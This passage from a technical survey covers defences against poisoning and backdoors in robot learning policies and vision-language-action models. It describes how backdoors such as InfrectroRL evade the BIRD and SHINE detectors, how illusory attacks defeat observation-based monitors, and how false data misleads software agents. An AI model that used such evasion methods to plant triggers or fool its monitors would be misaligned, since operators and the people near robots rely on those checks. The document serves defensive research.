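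Gaze data should help against a cue that an attacker adds to the images afterwards. If a person had driven the car in the racing game, the gaze records would have shown no particular interest in the corner with the red patch. But because λ has to be small, the learner might still rely on a patch that predicts the action well enough. A cue in the room during the demonstration is harder to counter, because people look at things that light up, and a demonstrator who picks up the attacker's cup has to look at it. Someone who sells demonstrations could also falsify their gaze data.

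Zhang and colleagues use a related idea to defend against their own backdoor in industrial robot arms. Their monitor uses clean demonstrations to identify which parts of the image are relevant to the task. If the model attends strongly to other areas, the monitor flags a possible trigger and cleans up the image. Because it focuses on areas away from the task, it could miss a trigger like the inverted cup, which belongs among the objects on the table.

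### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, leave the policy's inputs alone and look for the demonstrations that teach it the wrong thing. They first train a policy on all the data and record some trial runs, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1. An influence function then estimates, without retraining, how the policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more. It does so from the direction in which that demonstration pushes the policy's parameters and from the curvature of the training error. Each demonstration's score is

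average over trial runs of (outcome × effect of the demonstration on the actions taken in that run)

Suppose that giving one demonstration more weight in training would make the robot's actions more likely by 1 unit in each of five successful runs and by 2 units in each of five failed runs. The demonstration's score is (5 × 1 − 5 × 2)/10 = −0.5, so it is a candidate for removal. The researchers remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and train again.

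One experiment tested the removal of misleading demonstrations on a real robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf. The arm had to pull vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally if not. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but horizontal pulls mostly appeared in front of a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy trained on all the demonstrations often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 runs. Removing the misleading demonstrations, mainly horizontal pulls in front of white, raised the success rate to 84 per cent. A rival method that compares the situations in successful and failed runs identified the stacked book, instead of the background, as the cause of the failures.

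In another task, two thirds of the demonstrations showed a bin being slid under a shelf, and the rest showed it being lifted into position first. The researchers secretly changed the bin's weight distribution so sliding no longer worked. The original policy failed every time, while policies trained on selected data succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of runs. Selection does not always help. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The calculation also takes about as much computation as training the policy, and it scores each demonstration separately, so it can overlook demonstrations that matter only as a group.

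CUPID worked on the bookshelf because the white background was present in every trial run and caused failures that the program could trace. Two poisoned demonstrations with a blue cup would cause few failures in runs without a cup, so their scores would give little reason to remove them. If the engineers tested with a cup on the table, the same calculation could identify the poisoned demonstrations. CUPID also needs accurate records of success and failure. An attacker who made every success look like a failure, and vice versa, would reverse the sign of every score, and the program would discard the most useful demonstrations.

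*ATHENA* (2026) adapts CUPID's scores to the much larger model π0. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also applies influence functions to robot data. One version of its method measures how each record affects the error on validation data. If the validation data contain the same false cue as the training data, a low error does not show that the policy has avoided it.

Engineers can also add recordings that break a correlation. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate copies of robot videos with new backgrounds or lighting. Too many artificial videos can make training unstable, so a program chooses the proportion by measuring how consistent the images' features remain. For π0 and another policy, success in unfamiliar conditions rose by more than 54 per cent. The generator follows the outlines in the original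 video so that the movements still fit the scene. The copies would break a link between a movement and a background colour, but a cup that an attacker had placed in the scene would probably keep its outline in every copy, and so stay linked to the movement.

### Planning for the worst hidden factor

A reinforcement learner can pick up false correlations from its own experience. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that trains where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Hidden factors, such as people's daily routines, make daylight and heavy traffic occur together, though daylight does not cause the traffic. If a special event fills the roads at night, a policy that relied on darkness as a sign of light traffic may fail.

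Standard robust reinforcement learning prepares for any small change in the transition kernel. A narrow range of changes leaves out busy nights, and a wide one includes so many impossible worlds that the policy becomes too cautious. Ding and colleagues instead vary only the distribution of the hidden factor and look for the policy π that solves

maximize over π the lowest value of V(π, P), for all distributions P within a distance σ of the one in training

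V is the total expected reward. The physical response to each action, given the hidden factor, stays the same throughout.

The lamp and the gate fit this description if the hidden factor is the combined state of the timer and the lamp. In training, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Once the attacker leaves, each has a probability of 0.25. The total variation distance between the two distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.4. A robot that plans for every distribution within 0.4 of the training distribution therefore also plans for the world without the attacker. It waits at a lit lamp, which is the right decision when a passage earns 1 point and a collision loses 3.

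A theorem supports the approach for large changes. When the hidden factor has two values and σ is above one half, in some problems the standard robust policy earns at least T/8 less than the new one over T steps in the worst case, no matter how wide a range it was designed to handle. Each step earns at most 1 point, so the gap is at least an eighth of the highest possible total. The researchers constructed these problems for the proof, which does not show how common they are.

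In practice, nobody knows the hidden factor, so the RSC-SAC algorithm imitates changes in it. It takes a recorded state and replaces one value, such as brightness, with the value from another record that has a very different brightness but is otherwise as similar as possible. A learned model with as few causal links as possible then predicts the next state and reward, and the agent trains on a mix of real and altered records.

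The researchers built eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, each with a correlation that they broke after training. The table shows two of these tasks. In "Brightness", the number of vehicles was correlated with the time of day, and in "Door", the position of the handle was correlated with that of the door. A reward of 1 equals what an ordinary agent earned before the correlation was broken.

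| Method | Correlation intact, average of eight tasks | Correlation broken, average of eight tasks | Brightness, broken | Door, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, an ordinary algorithm | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ATLA, trained against falsified states | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

ATLA trains against an adversary that makes small, harmful changes to what the agent observes. On average, this training did not protect the agent when a correlation broke. RSC-SAC's protection was just as specific. In a lifting task with strong random noise, the RSC-SAC agent scored 0.44, about the same as the ordinary agent's 0.46.

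The tests used short lists of numbers as states, not camera images, and did not include attacks on the agent. Swapping values should weaken a planted correlation if the cue is one of the numbers, but it would not undo an altered mechanism. If a wire connects the lamp to the gate, the learned model predicts that lighting the lamp opens the gate, and the altered records contain the same false prediction. Swapping can also break true links, and when more than 80 per cent of the records were altered, the agent did much worse even with the correlation intact.

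### Learning to recognise interference

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference*, describe an agent that estimates whether its current observation is reliable. During training, a simulator disturbs each observation with a fixed probability and labels it as disturbed or clean. The agent's network, called a causal inference Q-network, learns to predict this label. It estimates the value of actions with one part for disturbed observations and another for clean ones. After training, the agent receives no labels, so it uses its own prediction to choose between the two parts.

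The disturbances were random noise, blank screens, frozen images and adversarial examples calculated to disrupt the agent's choice. The cart-and-pole test measured how often an agent chose the same action as it would have from the clean observation. When adversarial examples replaced 20 per cent of the observations, the new network chose the same action 98.5 per cent of the time and an ordinary Q-network 9.7 per cent. When they replaced 30 per cent, the figures were 98.1 and 1.2 per cent.

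The protection depended on whether the learner had met the same kind of disturbance in training. The table shows one version's scores under several kinds of disturbance, each affecting 20 per cent of observations. A score of 195 counts as solving the task.

| Disturbance in training | Tested on noise | Tested on adversarial examples | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 195.1 | 154.2 | 96.3 |
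| Adversarial examples | 153.9 | 195.0 | 105.1 |
| Both | 195.0 | 195.0 | 195.0 |

The attacker in these tests struck at random moments and did not try to make disturbed observations look clean to the network. A real attacker could choose its moments and disguise the disturbance. The tests also concern evasion, since the agent trained with correct labels. In a poisoning attack, the engineers would not know which readings were false, and if they did, they could delete them. The network learns when to distrust its sensors, which helps with false readings but not with a lamp that really lights up whenever the gate opens.

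### When a robot's own experiments protect it

Random starts and trial runs are both experiments, and a robot can carry out its own. Experiments are the best protection against a planted correlation, because the attacker has to control the cue and the robot takes that control away. Experiments can also be quick. If the lamp has no effect and the robot lights it in ten trials at moments chosen by coin flip, the gate has only about a 1 per cent chance of opening nine or more times. If the lamp raised the gate's chance of opening to 90 per cent, this would happen in 74 per cent of such tests.

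If an attacker rewires the gate or falsifies its sensor, the experiment supports the false rule however often the robot repeats it. The experiment protects the robot only if the gate responds as it will in deployment and the robot learns the result through a channel the attacker does not control.

Experiments still make the attacker's work harder. An attacker can plant a correlation just by operating a lamp, but fooling a coin-flip test requires rewiring the gate or falsifying two readings in every five. The attacker also has to keep this up for as long as the robot experiments, because the robot gets the right answer if the tampering stops when testing starts. If the robot repeats the test at a second gate, the attacker has to tamper with both gates.

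No study has tested a robot that deliberately checks its causal beliefs against an attacker trying to mislead it. The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learners, which explore by acting. Agents trained in the Daze simulator chose their own actions and still learned the attacker's rule, because the simulator determined what each action did. In Lu, Willi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could only send messages that had no effect on the world, and exploration still did not protect the agents. The agents could vary their actions but not the messages, so they never ran the experiment that would have shown the correlation was not causal.

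Experiments offer little protection against backdoors because a robot cannot test a cue that it has never seen or cannot change. Even with full control of ten two-position objects, it would produce a particular combination on average only once in 1,024 random trials, so an attacker who uses a combination as the trigger can expect most short tests to miss it.

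## Defences that detect or limit tampering

A robot's own experiments cannot expose a rewired gate, a falsified gate sensor or a trigger that the robot never encounters. Developers have other chances to find such tampering or limit its effects, starting before training, but most research concerns later defences. Of the 61 defences in the survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues, 46 protect the interface through which a model issues actions, only 12 protect the supply of data and models, and 2 protect long-term memory and other stored context. Some defences count in more than one group.

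### Tracing data and code to their source

A supplier can sign a recording by computing a short code from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the key's holder and has not changed since, so a customer can detect tampering in transit. However, a dishonest supplier can sign altered recordings, and the signature does not reveal missing records. False readings can also carry valid signatures, for example when a mirror causes errors in a LiDAR's measurements.

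Attackers can also steal the stored keys. Liu, Guo and colleagues list a demonstration of this against a secured version of ROS 2, a common software framework for robots.

Training code needs the same checks as data. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, hid a backdoor in the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores an agent's recent experience. Developers usually download this component and rarely read it. Every policy trained with the altered buffer acquires the backdoor, even one being retrained to remove a backdoor. The researchers recommend verifying each component and tracking where each model came from. They cite a real case in which installation tools installed a malicious package called torchtriton instead of the genuine one.

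Developers can also limit what each source may influence. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) tested this on software agents. In one example, an agent must order from the highest-rated restaurant, and a dishonest restaurant writes a false rating of 4.9 into its description tags. The text contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions misses it. PIPES labels each part of the incoming data with its source and the kind of information it should contain. Tags may describe food but may not set ratings, so PIPES removes the claim.

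Across six sets of tasks, PIPES reduced the attackers' average success rate from 84.7 to 2.3 per cent, even though they could see the defence's reasoning and revise their text after each failure. The agents did their normal tasks about as well with the defence (92.5 per cent) as without it (90.6 per cent). A robot developer could adopt a similar rule, under which a supplier's "success" label could never override the customer's own force sensor. But the rule would not catch a planted correlation, because a video that happens to contain a lamp stays within its role.

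Screening the records themselves is harder. TRIM and CUSUM did poorly against the most carefully hidden false records in the world-model experiments. People can catch cruder attacks. Someone who watched all 202 demonstrations for one of the real-arm tasks would have seen two in which the arm moved a blue cup for no reason. But nobody can watch a million recordings that closely, and a viewer would not notice a shift of a few millimetres.

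### Comparing a simulator with the real world

A few real trials can expose an altered mechanism. Suppose the gate in a simulator opens 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is on. Engineers turn on a real lamp beside a real gate 20 times and reject the simulator if the gate opens fewer than 15 times. If the real gate's probability of opening is 0.5, they will reject the simulator about 98 per cent of the time. If that probability is 0.9, they will do so only about 1 per cent of the time.

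This defence works only for relations that someone thinks to measure. Daze, the simulator that takes control away from the agent, behaves normally until it shows a trigger. Engineers could look for such faults by replaying a real robot's recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the movements. If the trigger follows 1 per cent of normal steps and each wrong response leads to eight random steps, about 7 per cent of all steps would ignore the replayed action. An attacker could avoid this check by delaying the attack until the simulator has been used for several hours.

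No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers must allow for some error, and an attacker can hide a change within that allowance. If the change is small enough, the earlier bound on errors in the transition probabilities limits the harm it can do.

### Learning that tolerates some false data

Robust estimation reduces the influence of a few bad sources without identifying them. Suppose ten robots at different sites each estimate how often the gate opens when the lamp is on. Nine get 0.5, and the tenth, whose sensor an attacker has tampered with, gets 0.9. The mean is 0.54, but the median is 0.5 and would stay there even if the tenth robot reported 1. The median fails when the attacker controls half the sites. It also hides real differences between sites, such as one where the lamp does open the gate.

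Other methods train a policy to cope with false observations. The older SA-MDP method penalizes a policy whose actions change when its input changes slightly. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) has the agent consider every state that could have produced a reading. If an attacker can shift a robot's reported position by at most 2 metres, a reading of 5 metres means the robot is somewhere between 3 and 7 metres. For each action, the agent finds the lowest value over this range, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. If driving on earns 1 point in most of these positions but loses 3 points in one of them, and waiting earns 0 everywhere, the agent waits.

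The agent can narrow the range of possible positions by remembering its earlier readings and movements. After moving forward 1 metre, it must be between 4 and 8 metres. If the next reading is 9, the true position is between 7 and 11, and only positions between 7 and 8 fit both ranges. For camera images, Sun and Zheng add a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to turn a disturbed image back into a plausible one.

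The method's reported results are much better than those of older methods under strong attacks and similar under weak ones. The method can make an agent too cautious, because the worst state it considers may be up to twice the attacker's limit away from the true one. More importantly, the agent must see true states during training. The method therefore protects a trained robot from evasion but would not correct a robot that had learned from a falsified gate sensor.

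### A certificate based on voting

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a certain size can change a result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, certify how many poisoned trajectories, or recorded runs, a learner can tolerate when it trains only on existing records. The simplest certificate of this kind relies on a vote. With 1,000 recordings, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers assign each recording to one of 50 groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on that recording's contents.
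2. They train a separate policy on each group, which has about 20 recordings.
3. In every situation, the robot takes the action with the most votes. Suppose that 36 policies vote to wait, 10 to drive and 4 to turn back.
4. Adding or deleting one recording affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, a vote moves from "wait" to "drive", which reduces the lead of 26 votes by 2.
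5. After 12 such changes, "wait" still leads by 24 votes to 22. After 13, the two are tied at 23.

The robot will therefore wait in this situation even if the attacker adds or deletes any 12 recordings. The certificate covers only 6 altered recordings, because an altered recording may fall into a different group and so counts as two changes. The proof doesn't depend on what the false recordings show. For instance, two added demonstrations with a blue cup could influence at most 2 of the 50 policies.

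Reliable records of who supplied the data would make the vote harder to manipulate. If engineers put all of a supplier's recordings in the same group, a dishonest supplier controls only one vote, however many false recordings it sends.

One drawback of this protection is that each policy learns from only 2 per cent of the data. Training 50 large VLAs would also be expensive, and voting on continuous movements is harder than voting on whether to wait or drive. Wu and colleagues also certify a lower bound on total reward. In tests on three environments, they found that combining votes over several time steps could greatly improve the certificates. But a certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable. If the attacker's lamp appears in all 1,000 recordings, all 50 policies may rely on it.

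Another approach adds random noise during training so that no single trajectory has much influence. In the simplest version, adding or removing one trajectory changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, and adding or removing r trajectories changes it by a factor of at most e^(rε). If rewards are never negative, the expected reward after poisoning is at least e^(−rε) times the expected reward without it. With ε = 0.005, this guarantees about 37 per cent of the clean expected reward after 200 trajectories are added or removed, and about 14 per cent after 400.

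*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses more refined versions of this argument. Its tests include two attacks on a simulated running robot, with 10 or 20 per cent of the trajectories poisoned. The certified bound is conservative because it must hold for the worst possible attack.

### Searching a trained policy for backdoors

Developers who download a finished policy can't protect its training, so they have to examine the policy itself. BIRD and SHINE, two leading defences for reinforcement learning, look mainly for a trigger in the agent's observations and then retrain the agent to remove the trigger's effect. Vyas and colleagues built a backdoor called InfrectroRL that evaded both.

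The InfrectroRL attack needs no training data. The attacker edits a few parameters of a finished policy and could then upload it again under a similar name. The edits make one neuron in the first layer respond only to the pixels where the trigger will appear. Suppose the trigger is nine white pixels, each with brightness 1. The neuron multiplies each brightness by 10, adds the results and subtracts 89.5. With the full trigger, it outputs 90 − 89.5 = 0.5. If a single pixel has brightness 0.9, the result is −0.5, which the network sets to zero. Edited neurons in later layers amplify any positive output until the policy takes the attacker's chosen action.

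The table compares average game scores after each defence with those for TrojDRL, an older backdoor. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Game | SHINE: TrojDRL | SHINE: InfrectroRL | BIRD: TrojDRL | BIRD: InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

Both defences restored good play against TrojDRL, but against InfrectroRL the agent still lost almost every point in Pong. Vyas and colleagues blame the defences' focus on observations and suggest examining the activity of neurons instead. A search for the trigger might also fail because the switch in the example outputs exactly zero for nearly every image, so a program that changes an image step by step gets no sign that it is approaching the trigger.

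InfrectroRL shows that a downloaded policy can pass two respected tests and still be unsafe. It is not a case of causal mis-learning, because nobody trained these agents on false experience.

### Detecting triggers in VLAs

Newer defences monitor a VLA while it runs. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the trigger from the image before the robot acts. It first records how a measure of the network's uncertainty varies across the image and between layers in clean runs. When a new image falls outside the normal range, the program temporarily hides small regions, each covering at most about 6 per cent of the image. If hiding one of them returns the measure to normal, the program fills that region in from its surroundings. If none does, the system switches to a safe mode.

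The main tests of TrustVLA used BadVLA, a backdoor that makes a VLA fail when a patch is in view. On four groups of simulated tasks, the trigger reduced the success rate to zero, and TrustVLA raised it to between 84.0 and 97.6 per cent. Compressing the images or adding noise to them had no effect on the backdoor. On a real arm, with a purple block as the trigger, TrustVLA raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 15 of 30 for moving strawberries and from 1 to 24 of 30 for stacking blocks. Without the trigger, the same backdoored model had succeeded in 17 and 28 runs respectively.

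*TMT* (October 2026) found much weaker protection against two other backdoors. GoBA uses a physical box to redirect the robot towards the attacker's goal. DropVLA makes the robot open its gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image. TMT's own detector learns from clean runs how a VLA normally represents its inputs and how those representations change from layer to layer. The researchers fitted the detectors on three simulated tasks and tested them on others.

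| Backdoor | TrustVLA: attacks detected | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: attacks detected | TMT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |

TrustVLA raised alarms more often in clean runs than in runs with GoBA's box, although Fu and colleagues intended it to handle triggers that include physical objects. The developers of a rival method reported this comparison, which they call post hoc. A version tuned by Fu and colleagues might have done better.

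TMT would probably detect less if the first attack came during an unfamiliar task. On unfamiliar tasks with DropVLA, the part that examines inputs caught only 15.2 per cent of attacks, and detection depended almost entirely on the part that follows changes between layers. TMT chooses which layers to follow only after it has flagged and confirmed an attack on a familiar task. It also raised the alarm for DropVLA an average of 5.7 planning steps after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot could have dropped what it was holding.

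On a real robot arm, TMT and RND both detected every GoBA attack on two unfamiliar tasks, with no false alarms. RND is an older, simpler method that had caught less than 1 per cent of GoBA attacks on unfamiliar tasks in simulation, so the real-arm test may have been too easy to show which detector is better.

### Repairing a poisoned policy

Once engineers know the trigger, they may be able to train a backdoor away. *TMT* describes a method that uses a frozen copy of the poisoned policy as a teacher. The teacher controls the robot in a clean scene, and the same actions are repeated in a scene that is identical except for the trigger. A second copy of the policy then learns to produce the teacher's clean-scene actions in both scenes. With the trigger present, success at the original tasks rose from almost zero to between 92.2 and 95.5 per cent for the three backdoors. Success without the trigger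 fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Engineers need the trigger to create the second scene, so the method can't remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

When an attack alters how the environment works, the learned policy is wrong even without a trigger, so it needs a different repair. *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, 2023) proposes one for victims of attacks like those that changed the terrain and wind. In the preparation stage, many learning systems pool what they have learned about how their environments work. In the diagnosis stage, a poisoned agent uses this shared knowledge to infer how its deployment environment behaves. In the recovery stage, it generates simulated experience of that environment and retrains on it.

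Diagnosis can be quick if the possible mechanisms differ clearly. Suppose a robot that trained with the attacker's wire lights the lamp ten times in deployment, and the gate opens on five of them. That result is about 165 times as likely if the true probability of opening is 0.5 as if it is 0.9. Xu reports that the method recovered poisoned policies in a grid world and in balancing a pole on a cart. The tests also varied the share of poisoned systems in the preparation stage, because an attacker could also corrupt the shared knowledge.

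### False observations that look normal

Many detectors compare each observation with what a model of the world predicts. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can sometimes make this comparison useless. In the cart-and-pole task, for example, the attacker runs a second, simulated cart and shows the agent only that one. The agent's actions move both carts, so the agent sees a pole that responds correctly to every push while the real pole falls over.

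For the attack to be undetectable, the imaginary cart must start in each state as often as a real cart would, for example by mirroring the real cart's starting state. It must also respond to each action with the same probabilities as a real cart. Every sequence of observations is then equally likely with or without the attack, so a detector that uses only the observations and the agent's own actions will raise the alarm equally often in both cases. If engineers set it to give false alarms in 3 per cent of normal runs, it will flag 3 per cent of attacked runs, however much data it collects.

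Such perfect attacks are not always possible. If the robot always starts in the same known state and its actions have fully predictable effects, only the true sequence of observations fits its actions. The proof also assumes that the robot can't see its true reward, because seeing it could reveal the attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers to balance harm against detectability. Their detector caught nearly all attacks of two older kinds but very few of the new ones. Ten people who watched videos of the cart and of a pendulum had similar difficulty detecting the new attacks. The table shows how much each attack reduced the agent's reward, where 0 is normal performance and higher numbers mean more harm. Smoothing adds random noise to the observations, and ATLA trains the agent against an adversary.

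| Attack | No defence | Smoothing | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNP, an older attack | 97 | 97 | – |
| SA-MDP, an older attack | 87 | 62 | 79 |
| Trained to be hard to detect | 67 | 59 | 65 |
| Perfectly undetectable | 57 | 53 | 65 |

The hidden attacks did less harm than the older ones, but the defences barely reduced that harm. The detector had learned what normal observations look like from runs without an attack. A robot that saw only the attacker's imaginary world from the start would be worse off, because it would have no clean statistics to compare its observations with.

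### What a trusted measurement adds

The proof does not apply if the robot has one measurement that the attacker can't alter. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such a measurement reality feedback. When they left part of the observation untouched and trained the agent against an adversary, the agent learned to use that part. Seeing the true position of the pole helped more than seeing the true position of the cart, so the trusted sensor should measure what matters most to the task.

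A trusted sensor does not have to run all the time to detect tampering. The attacker had to falsify 40 readings in 100 to make an irrelevant lamp appear to open the gate. If the robot pushes against the gate in ten trials chosen at random, after the gate sensor has reported, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one push contradicts a false reading. This works only if the attacker does not know in advance which trials the robot will check.

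Comparing two ordinary sensors also helps if the attacker can't falsify both consistently. Wheel sensors, for example, can expose a slowly drifting satellite position. Two LiDARs would be little help against a mirror that can mislead both. Liu, Guo and colleagues similarly warn that a second AI model used to check a robot's plans may approve the first model's mistake if both rely on the same false picture of the world.

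### Limits on speed and force

Moving slowly limits the damage a robot can do if every other defence fails and it acts on a false belief. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second, but only about 6 centimetres from 0.5 metres per second. If it hits a shut gate at the lower speed, the impact has a sixteenth of the energy.

In the gate example, a robot that wrongly trusts the lamp loses 1 point per trial on average. If a speed limit cut the collision penalty from 3 points to half a point, the robot would gain 0.25 points per trial on average. Acting on its belief would then be worthwhile, even though the belief would still be false.

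Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend low speeds, low forces and an independent emergency stop for physical security tests. For robots in use, they suggest fast geometric checks on every movement and slower checks by a large model when something looks unusual. These limits can't stop gentle but harmful actions, such as dropping a screw. Attackers can also exploit these limits. The survey describes attacks that make an LLM-controlled robot stop repeatedly by triggering its safety responses, so that it never finishes its work.
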